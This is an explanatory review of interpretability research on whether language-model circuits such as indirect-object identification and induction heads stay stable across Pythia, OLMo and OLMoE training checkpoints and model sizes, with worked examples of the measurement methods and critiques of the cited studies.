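# Stability of neural network circuits across training checkpoints and model scale

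## What is a circuit, and what could stay the same in one?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until these predictions are good. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover it. Much of the field works with circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections that can, on its own, reproduce the model's behaviour on one task, such as working out which of two people received a gift.

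Researchers have found most of their circuits by studying a single small model after its training was finished. The usual choice is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call it the model that circuit researchers study most often, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it on the gift problem. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that the models people actually use are far larger, and that their developers often continue training them or fine-tune them for particular jobs. So a published circuit might be common to language models in general or specific to the one set of weights in which it was found.

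Research plans depend on whether the same structures form in models of every size. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Successor Heads* that if they do, small models may be the best place to look for them. If they don't, effort should go into methods that work directly on large models.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps a long vector, called the residual stream, at each token's position. The vector begins as an encoding of the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. In the notation of *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), attention layer $i$ changes the stream from $x_i$ to $x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i)$, where $h_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each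 token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads and MLP layers both write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of its weights determine which tokens it attends to, and the rest determine what it copies from them. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so any information it uses from earlier tokens must come through a head. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting from zero, as in (10, 7) or L10 H7.

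Since every component adds its output to one running sum, each component's input contains the outputs of all earlier components. A graph of the model therefore has an edge, or connection, from each component to every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs as separate destinations. A circuit keeps a small fraction of these edges.

### Testing a circuit by corrupting the rest

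The best-known task is indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 such prompts. A difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$.

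Each prompt has a corrupted twin that differs in one detail and has a different answer. Here it is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which calls for "John". To test a proposed circuit, a researcher first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every component's output. The researcher then runs the clean prompt, but lets only the circuit's own edges carry clean values. All the others carry the stored, corrupted ones. The input to a component $v$ becomes

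$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u$$

where $z_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$ on the current run, $z'_u$ is its stored output from the corrupted run, and $i_e$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. If the model still prefers "Mary", the circuit is faithful. This is a severe test. Circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's edges, so nearly everything else in the network is pushing towards "John".

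Hanna and colleagues compute the degree of faithfulness as $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $m$ is the score with only the circuit intact, $b$ is the whole model's score on clean prompts and $b'$ is its score on corrupted ones. If a model scores 3.5 on clean prompts and −3.5 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 6.3/7, or 0.9. This value depends on how the prompts are corrupted. In Hanna and colleagues' own IOI prompts, the corrupted version replaces the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves the two original names about equally likely. $b'$ is then near zero, and the same circuit score of 2.8 would give a faithfulness of about 0.8. Tigges and colleagues, who use the swapped names, look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance.

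IOI is one of four tasks in their study, and the same four recur in later work on checkpoints.

| Task | Prompt | Expected | Corrupted prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | logit difference |
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | any of 33 to 99 | The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17 | probability difference |
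| Gendered-Pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he | So Mary is such a good cook, isn't | logit difference |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | The key on the cabinet | probability difference |

Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement each have several right answers, but a logit difference can compare only one right token with one wrong one. The score for these tasks is therefore the total probability of the right answers minus the total probability of the wrong ones. In the war example, the score is $\sum_{y=33}^{99} p(y) - \sum_{y=00}^{32} p(y)$.

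Tigges and colleagues chose all four tasks because they are easy enough for even small models to learn. They think it quite possible that results would differ on harder tasks, which allow a wider variety of algorithms.

### What the heads do

A faithful circuit lists parts and connections but doesn't explain what each part does. The basic method for finding out is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what depended on it. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that later components may never have received in training. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they instead used the component's average output over similar sentences with unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in that position but removes the information about which name it is.

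Ablating a component affects everything downstream at once, whereas path patching replaces the signal along one chosen route with the signal from another input and leaves the other routes unchanged. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, illustrate this with MLP 10 and the war prompt. On the direct route from MLP 10 to the logits, they substitute MLP 10's output on the "1701" prompt, while the attention heads and MLP of layer 11 still receive the original signal. If the prediction changes, the effect must come through the direct route and not through a later component.

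Using these tools, Wang and colleagues traced the IOI answer backwards from the logits and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Together, the heads identify the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat and where it appeared before. Induction heads also detect the repeat, but differently. Under the working definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), when a text contains A B and then A again, an induction head attends to B and raises its probability. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) later described a second kind of induction head that copies whole words rather than single tokens. In IOI,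 induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", and this attention serves as a pointer to the repeated name.

S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name-mover heads' attention away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction.

A copy-suppression head lowers the probability of a token that earlier components already predict and that has appeared in the text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "All's fair in love and", where the early layers of GPT-2 small predict a second "love" and L10 H7 lowers its probability, which makes "war" more likely. On IOI prompts, the same head lowers the probability of the correct name. A successor head raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday".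 Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. These heads contribute to Greater-Than.

Each role has its own test, which a researcher can apply to any head in any model. For name-movers, Wang and colleagues compute what a head would write if it attended only to a name, and check whether that name is among the top five tokens. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for their three name-movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head. The test for induction heads uses a repeated string of random tokens, so that phrases memorised in training can't raise the score. These scores let a researcher follow a role through training without assuming that the same head always performs it.

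A faithful circuit need not contain every component that can do the job. The IOI circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little took over the copying. The researchers added these backup heads to the circuit, but a search for the most damaging combinations of removals still found cases where the circuit and the full model behaved very differently.

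They also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again drove the answer directly, but not all of them attended to the two names, which suggested a more complicated mechanism than the smaller model's name-mover heads.

### Where the checkpoints come from

Following a circuit through training requires checkpoints, copies of the weights saved along the way, and for most models outsiders have only the final one. The main exception is Pythia, a family of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for this kind of research. The original release ran from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the family now has ten sizes, starting at 14 million. All sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so a difference between two of them at the same step is not due to the training data.

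Each training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Step 2,000 falls at about 4.2 billion tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps uses about 300 billion. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. After the first thousand steps, the checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a change that appears and disappears between two checkpoints won't show up in the saved weights.

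A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its number of attention heads. Pythia-160m has 144, the same as GPT-2 small, and Pythia-2.8b has 1,024. But Pythia-1b has only 128, because its designers made the heads wider.

Researchers still use the suite. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows individual heads through all 154 checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs with different random seeds for each of five small model sizes. Other models with open checkpoints include OLMo and OLMoE, both from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks.

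### Four things that could be stable

"The circuit is stable" can mean at least four things: the same components take part, the same connections join them, the components carry out the same algorithm, or the circuit appears at the same point in training.

Suppose a small model solves IOI with three attention heads in sequence. Head (3, 1) detects that "John" is a repeat, head (6, 2) carries that information to the end of the sentence, and head (8, 4) copies the other name. The circuit first becomes measurable at 4 billion training tokens. A researcher maps it at step 20,000 and examines it again at step 80,000.

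On the second visit, head (8, 4) no longer copies names, and head (8, 7) does it instead. The components have changed, but the algorithm hasn't, and neither has the date of emergence, since it is already in the past. Whether the connections have changed depends on how the heads are labelled. If they are labelled by number, a new edge has replaced the one from (6, 2) to (8, 4), but if they are labelled by role, the diagram is unchanged.

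The connections can also change while all three heads keep the same functions. For example, (3, 1) might begin to send its signal directly to (8, 4) as well as through (6, 2).

The IOI circuit suggests how a model's algorithm could change while its heads and wiring stay the same. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit's S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. A model could shift from relying on the position signal to relying on the name signal without gaining or losing an edge. This would count as a new algorithm if the old one were described as "ignore the position where the repeated name first stood", but not if it were described more broadly as "discard the repeated name", which covers both versions.

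Testing whether a circuit's date of emergence stays the same requires a second training run, because a circuit first forms only once per run. If the same three-step circuit formed at 8 billion tokens in a larger model trained on the same data, only the date would differ.

Head numbers are meaningful only within a single training run. Head (8, 4) in one model has no counterpart in a model of a different size, or even in one of the same size trained from a different seed. Researchers can compare roles, algorithms and timing across such models, but not whether they use the same heads. That comparison is possible within one run, but it can be misleading. Counting the heads that two circuits share would register the replacement of (8, 4) as a change but miss the shift from one signal to the other.

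## How are circuits from different checkpoints and model sizes compared?

Wang and colleagues mapped the IOI circuit by hand in one finished model. Following a circuit through training requires a new map at every checkpoint, which is too much manual work, so Tigges and colleagues automated the mapping. They ran it on Pythia models at all 154 checkpoints for each of the four tasks. Their procedure scores every edge in a model, then searches for the smallest set of top-scoring edges that can still do the task.

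### Extracting a circuit at every checkpoint

The direct way to score an edge is to corrupt that edge alone and measure how much worse the model performs. This takes a separate run for every edge, so the cost grows quickly with model size. Tigges and colleagues instead use EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a method from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov that estimates the effect of every edge from a few gradients. The score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

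$$s(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\right|_{x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $L$ is the loss on the task, $\partial L/\partial v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$, and $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the two prompts. The difference $z'_u - z_u$ is how much corruption would change the signal, and the gradient is how sensitive the loss is to such a change. On the clean prompt alone, the gradient can be close to zero even for an important edge, because a confident model's loss barely responds to small changes. EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over $m$ points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the model, though Tigges and colleagues accept that corrupting edges individually would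 be more accurate.

The method ranks edges by absolute score, so an edge that pushes the model towards the wrong answer can also enter the circuit. A binary search between 1 edge and 5% of the model's edges then looks for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the whole model's performance. For GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, the upper limit would be about 1,620. The search would try the top 810 edges first, then about 405 if those were enough or about 1,215 if they were not, and finish after about 11 tests. It is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit only if adding edges never lowers performance. Some edges do lower it, so the search can miss a slightly smaller circuit.

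At very early checkpoints the model can barely do the task, so a circuit that recovers 80% of its performance tells us little. Tigges and colleagues say that circuits from this period are generally not meaningful. They extracted circuits from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Extraction would have required too much computation for Pythia-6.9b and Pythia-12b, so for those models they report only learning curves of task performance. The prompt sets were small, with 70 examples each for IOI and Gendered-Pronoun and 200 each for the other two tasks.

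Tigges and colleagues also ran the role tests on every head in each circuit. They added up the scores for each role across the circuit and tracked each total through training.

For IOI, Tigges and colleagues counted a head as holding a role at a given checkpoint only if it scored above 10% on the role's test and ablating it lowered the logit difference. They also measured how much each step of the algorithm mattered, as a ratio. For example, if ablating everything upstream of the name-movers lowers the logit difference by 2.0 through those heads, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.4, then the S-inhibition heads account for 70% of the upstream effect on the name-movers. They computed these ratios for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out Pythia-70m because it never learns IOI. For Pythia-160m they used every checkpoint after the circuit had formed,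 and for the larger models they used about a third of the available checkpoints.

### Counting shared components

The simplest comparison of two circuits is to count what they have in common. Jaccard similarity divides the number of items two sets share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Tigges and colleagues apply Jaccard similarity to nodes, meaning attention heads and MLP layers. Pythia-160m has 156 nodes, made up of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. If a circuit has 40 nodes at one checkpoint and 50 at another, and the two share 30, the union contains 60 nodes and the similarity is 30/60, or 0.50.

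Whether 0.50 is high depends on how much overlap would occur by chance. Random sets of 40 and 50 nodes from a pool of 156 would share about $40 \times 50/156 \approx 12.8$ nodes, for a similarity of about 0.17. Chance similarity rises quickly with circuit size. Two random sets of 100 nodes from the same pool would have a similarity of about 0.47, so a circuit that grows during training can seem more stable without being so. Chance similarity is lower in models with more nodes. Pythia-2.8b has 1,056, and random sets of 40 and 50 would have a similarity of only 0.02 there. A similarity of 0.50 would therefore be much stronger evidence of stability in the larger model if the circuits were the same size, but larger models tend to have larger circuits.

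Tigges and colleagues smooth their scores over time, and their description of the smoothing doesn't quite match their formula. They describe an exponentially weighted similarity with all previous checkpoints, but the printed formula, $\hat{x}_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t$, averages only the current score and the one before it. An ordinary exponential average would use the previous *smoothed* value, $\hat{x}_{t-1}$, and so depend on every earlier score. If the raw scores were 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the printed formula would give 0.5 at the third and fourth checkpoints and 0.8 at the fifth. The exponential average would give 0.5, 0.65 and 0.725 at those checkpoints. Both versions make a brief disruption look milder than it was.

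Comparing neighbouring checkpoints can miss slow change. If a 40-node circuit replaced one node between each checkpoint and the next, neighbouring circuits would share 39 of the 41 nodes found in either and score 0.95 every time, yet after 40 steps none of the original nodes might remain. Tigges and colleagues also compared each checkpoint's circuit with the final one. This comparison can detect gradual replacement, and in their data its scores fluctuated more than the smoothed scores.

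### Looking backwards from the final circuit

A researcher who already has a circuit for the finished model could track its heads back through the checkpoints instead of extracting a new circuit at each one. This takes much less compute and is a good way to find out when those heads acquired their roles. But it can only measure recall, the fraction of the final circuit already present at an earlier checkpoint.

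If the 50-node circuit in the earlier example came first and the 40-node circuit is the final one, recall is 30/40, or 0.75. The 20 nodes that dropped out don't affect recall. In a larger model, there could be 200 of them and recall would still be 0.75. A backward trace can therefore show a circuit steadily gaining nodes even when many heads joined and later left it.

Attention head L4 H6 in Pythia-160m copies names for part of training and then stops. Tigges and colleagues noticed it because they selected heads afresh at each checkpoint. If they had started with the name-mover heads from the final checkpoint, they would have had no reason to look at it.

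When a circuit is selected afresh at each checkpoint, an edge that ranks just above the cutoff at one checkpoint may rank just below it at the next. The circuit then appears to have lost a part even though the model has hardly changed, so some of the measured turnover will always come from the extraction method.

### Matching heads across models

Head numbers don't carry over from one training run to another, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in a layer, together with all their weights, doesn't change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the same function at the same position in two models trained from different seeds. Models of different sizes can also differ in their number of layers and heads. Pythia-160m has 12 layers of 12 heads and Pythia-410m has 24 layers of 16, so L20 H15 exists only in the larger one.

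Researchers therefore have to match heads by other criteria, such as role, relative depth or causal effect. Matching by role means finding heads that pass the same test in both models. Matching by relative depth pairs layer 6 of 12 with layer 12 of 24. Matching by causal effect means checking whether ablating a head in one model does the same damage as ablating its proposed counterpart in the other. Later work learns a mapping between models from data.

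Each kind of match can mislead if used alone. A role score often measures where a head attends, but not whether the model uses what the head copies. Relative depth narrows the search to a region of the model but can't identify a specific head. Ablating either of two heads can reduce performance equally even if they contribute to entirely different steps.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, gives a more complete account of what could match. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare cells in different brains, and they rely on properties such as function, timing and anatomical connections. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for model components:

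| Axis | What matches across models | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | what the component does | every model has heads that copy names |
| Positional | its absolute layer or relative depth | these heads are about halfway through each model |
| Developmental | when it appears in training | they appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | how it interacts with other components | they are in the layer just after another type of head |
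| Configurational | its geometry in weight or activation space | their weights occupy the same region |

For Trott, two circuits must at least match in function to count as the same. Matches on other axes, such as development and position, are separate claims, and any one could fail while the rest hold. Induction heads match unusually well on these axes. They appear in models of many sizes, develop along similar paths, occupy similar relative depths, and depend on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. In Trott's own experiment on training runs with different seeds, timing was more consistent than position.

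Tigges and colleagues make a functional and a developmental claim when they report that name-movers emerge at similar token counts in models of different sizes. Neither claim implies that the same kinds of heads supply the name-movers with information. That is a relational claim, and supporting it requires the path-patching ratios.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Heads are also a coarse unit, since one head can do several jobs. Many researchers prefer to study features, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to something recognisable, such as a plural noun. A sparse autoencoder finds them by learning a large dictionary of directions and rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few dictionary entries. But features have the same numbering problem, because autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce two dictionaries, and entry 500 in one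 has nothing to do with entry 500 in the other.

A crosscoder avoids it by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. It reads the same text through each checkpoint, combines the resulting activations $x_c$ into one list of feature values $f$, and then reconstructs every checkpoint's activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\mathrm{enc}}x_c + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b^c_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

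All checkpoints share the same feature values, but each has its own decoder $W^c_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which contains a direction for every feature. Training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on each feature proportional to its value times the length of its direction, called the decoder norm. If a feature plays no part in an early checkpoint, the loss is lowest when its decoder norm there is close to zero. The decoder norm therefore measures how strongly a feature is present at each checkpoint.

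Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160m and Pythia-6.9b, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints. Apart from features already present in the random starting weights, most began to form around step 1,000. In Pythia-160m, most of these later features were present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a feature that first appeared at step 1,000, which could be present in at most 21 checkpoints (66%) because the other 11 come before that step.

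This result depends on the crosscoder matching features correctly. If it split one lasting feature into two entries, the feature would seem to vanish and be replaced by a new one. Ge and colleagues argue that training should discourage both splitting, which wastes dictionary space, and merging unrelated features, which would spoil the reconstruction. They did, however, find some splitting among very active features.

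A feature can be present without helping with a particular task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured what happens to subject-verb agreement when a feature's value is set to zero. They estimated this indirect effect, $\mathrm{IE}$, from gradients, and divided a feature's effect at one checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all the checkpoints in the comparison:

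$$\mathrm{RelIE}_{i}^{c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

In Pythia-1b, a feature that detects prepositions scored 0.00 at 1 billion training tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.99 at 286 billion, so nearly all of its effect on agreement came late. Yet the model's accuracy had already passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed level. Among the most influential features, Bayazit and colleagues found many that mattered mainly at 4 billion tokens and many others that mattered mainly at 286 billion.

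Crosscoders solve the indexing problem for features, but these two studies apply them to one layer at a time. They can show that a feature became important, but not which components produce or use it. Bayazit and colleagues mention circuits as a next step.

### When different edges do the same job

Extraction noise limits what any count of shared parts can show. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this noise by keeping the model and task fixed and changing only the words in the prompts. The task is to continue a repeated sequence, so after A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the answer is D. They built four sets of prompts from words in different frequency bands, from rare to very common, and a fifth control set that mixed the bands according to how often each word occurs in the training data. They drew three samples of prompts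 from each set and extracted a circuit from each sample in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare and common words were found with ACDC (automated circuit discovery), an older method than EAP-IG. ACDC removes edges whose corruption barely changes the model's output. The circuits look specialised, since some edges appear only in those for rare words and others only in those for common words. These differences seem to grow with model size.

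| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy kept by the universal core | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

The overlaps are Jaccard similarities between sets of edges. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits for different bands have an overlap of 0.37, but two circuits for the same band overlap by only 0.39, so nearly all of the apparent difference between rare and common words is also present between circuits for the same kind of word. An overlap of 0.37 is still far above chance, because a circuit in this model keeps about 2.8% of the edges, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.01.

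The universal core, the set of edges that appear under all five conditions, keeps 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges outside the core are specialised by adding edges from one band's circuit back to the core and measuring accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Transfer efficiency, the ratio of the gain on other bands to the gain on the edges' own band, was therefore 97%. This suggests that the larger model's mechanisms for different kinds of words have much in common, even though the core alone keeps little of the circuit's accuracy.

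Bayat Makou and colleagues define the added edges as those found under only one condition. But in all five models, the gain on the home band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges appear to be all the edges in that band's circuit outside the core. The result still shows that one band's circuit works on another band's prompts, but it is weaker evidence about edges unique to a single band.

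A less strict definition of the core mostly resolves the puzzle. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every edge that appeared under at least three of the five conditions, these edges recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in all models above 70 million parameters. Larger models seem to have more interchangeable routes, so different extractions contain different routes and few edges appear in every extraction.

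Interchange tests, which don't rely on the extracted circuits, support the same conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the final position of a prompt in one band and inserted it into the model's run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output then matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was nearly the same when both prompts came from the same band.

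To check that these tests do not always find circuits interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two routes to an answer. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall an entry from a memorised table. They confirmed by ablation that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLPs for the table, and ran the same analysis on those six. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same route and 0.21 between circuits for different routes, compared with the 0.14 that circuit size alone would give. The edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −0.06. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

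Transfer between bands was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common ones, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits having more edges. When they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, the circuits again transferred well. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and the imbalance reversed in four of the five models, which fits their explanation. They tested only fully trained models from one family on two simple tasks, so their results don't measure how circuits change between checkpoints.

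At the circuit sizes ACDC chose, EAP-IG circuits recovered at most about 15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, and they needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover half. This is a problem for studies that compare circuits. Tigges and colleagues avoid circuits that don't work by setting an 80% threshold, but that threshold may also fill their circuits with edges of marginal importance, which can enter and leave from one checkpoint to the next. Bayat Makou and colleagues also object that Tigges and colleagues didn't test whether the structural changes they found made any functional difference.

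Low overlap between two checkpoints is therefore not enough to show that the model has adopted a different mechanism. A researcher would first need to extract the circuit several times at one checkpoint, to measure how much the method's results vary on their own, and then test the earlier circuit's edges in the later model. If those edges still support the task, the earlier circuit still works, and the low overlap is only weak evidence of a new mechanism. If they fail, other components probably now perform the task, but they may still carry out the same steps. Checking whether they do also requires the role scores and path patching.

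## When during pretraining do circuits form?

Researchers have studied the timing of emergence more for induction heads than for any other component. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads appear abruptly, within a narrow window early in training. During that window, the loss curve has a visible bump and the model quickly gets better at in-context learning, the use of earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Later papers often call this the induction phase transition, and they differ slightly on when it occurs. Tigges and colleagues cite a window of 2 to 5 billion training tokens, while Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite 1 to 3 billion.

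When a token A appears again in a text, an induction head predicts B, the token that followed A earlier. It can find B only because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already recorded, at B's position, that the token before it was A. A model therefore normally needs at least two attention layers to form induction heads. Neither head can complete the pattern alone, which may partly explain why induction heads form so suddenly.

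### Dates in the Pythia models

In the Pythia models, Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads form soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models begin to solve Greater-Than immediately afterwards. Successor heads, which also contribute to Greater-Than, form at about the same time. Name-mover heads form between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or as the model starts to solve IOI. Copy-suppression heads appear in the same period, but how quickly they form and how strong they become vary more from model to model. Subject-verb agreement also appears early, at about step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens).

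All of this happens within the first 3% of training. From step 1,000 on, Pythia's checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a role that emerges "just before" a behaviour may appear only one checkpoint earlier.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that the heads are responsible for the new abilities, since path patching shows that the heads matter and the heads appear when the abilities do. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because their total for each role counts only heads inside that checkpoint's circuit. The early circuits are unreliable and could have left out a head that was already copying names before the model could do IOI. The name-mover total would then rise along with the behaviour even if the head were older. Scoring every head at every checkpoint would avoid this problem.

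Larger models learned these tasks sooner only up to a point. Learning rates were roughly the same for all models above 70 million parameters on Gendered-Pronoun, and for all models above 160 million on Greater-Than. On IOI, the models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters were fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models had slower learning curves, more like that of Pythia-160m. Tigges and colleagues saw a similar pattern on SciQ, a harder set of science questions. This surprised them because other researchers had found that larger models learn some tasks faster.

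"LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale" suggests that name-mover heads can form only so quickly at any model size, which limits how soon the behaviour that depends on them can appear. This fits the models in which the study measured heads. But the study extracted no circuits from the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models, so it can't show whether name-mover heads also formed late there. It also had only one training run at each size, so the slower learning of the two largest models could be partly chance.

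### Dates in OLMo and OLMoE

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a single-author preprint from June 2026, Xu looked for the same transition beyond Pythia. The study covers one training run each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them on any one token. Xu describes ten checkpoints per model, each trained on roughly two to six times as many tokens as the last, but reports only eight for OLMoE in the limitations section.

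At each checkpoint, Xu gave the model 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair A B and ending with a second A. Xu measured how much attention each head paid from the second A to B, and classified the head as an induction head if this was at least 50 times what evenly spread attention would give. Evenly spread attention would put about 0.4% on B, so an induction head puts at least about 20% there.

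The threshold comes from a companion paper, Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), in which ablating every head above 50 in Pythia-410m eliminated the model's ability to complete these sequences. In the three larger models, heads above the threshold accounted for at least 94% of the ablation effect. But even the fully trained models rarely complete the sequences correctly. Pythia 1B gets 4.05% right, OLMo 1B 1.00% and OLMoE 4.80%. Xu's dates therefore mark when an attention pattern forms, and the models' skill at completing the sequences remains weak throughout training.

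| Model | First checkpoint with three induction heads | Sampled checkpoint before it | Heads that are attention sinks at that first checkpoint | First checkpoint at which half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 1.1 billion | 10.9% | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 10 billion | 0% | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | none | 3.5% | 419 billion |

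Induction heads were first detected three or four times later in OLMo and OLMoE than in Pythia, but the checkpoints are too coarse to show that they formed that much later. Each date is the first sampled checkpoint at which three heads qualified, so the heads could have formed at any time since the previous one. In a separate check on Pythia 1B, Xu found a head with a ratio of 125 at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, which agrees well with Tigges and colleagues. In OLMoE, the heads were already present at the first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens.

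Of the three models, only OLMo has a later date that could be real, but Xu's figures for it conflict. A table shows the first of the final heads present by 2 billion tokens and the second by 10 billion, while the text puts the first qualifying head at about 10 billion. OLMo's finished circuit has only three induction heads, so 23 billion tokens is closer to when the whole circuit formed than to when its first working part appeared. "Whole" here means only that the circuit has its full number of heads, because which heads belong to it can still change.

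Xu also measured when attention sinks form, defined here as heads that attend mainly to the first token regardless of the text. Sinks take much longer to become common than induction heads. They make up half of all heads only after about 11 times as many training tokens as induction heads need in OLMo, and 21 times as many in OLMoE. Xu concludes that induction heads and sinks arise in two separate transitions, which some accounts had treated as one.

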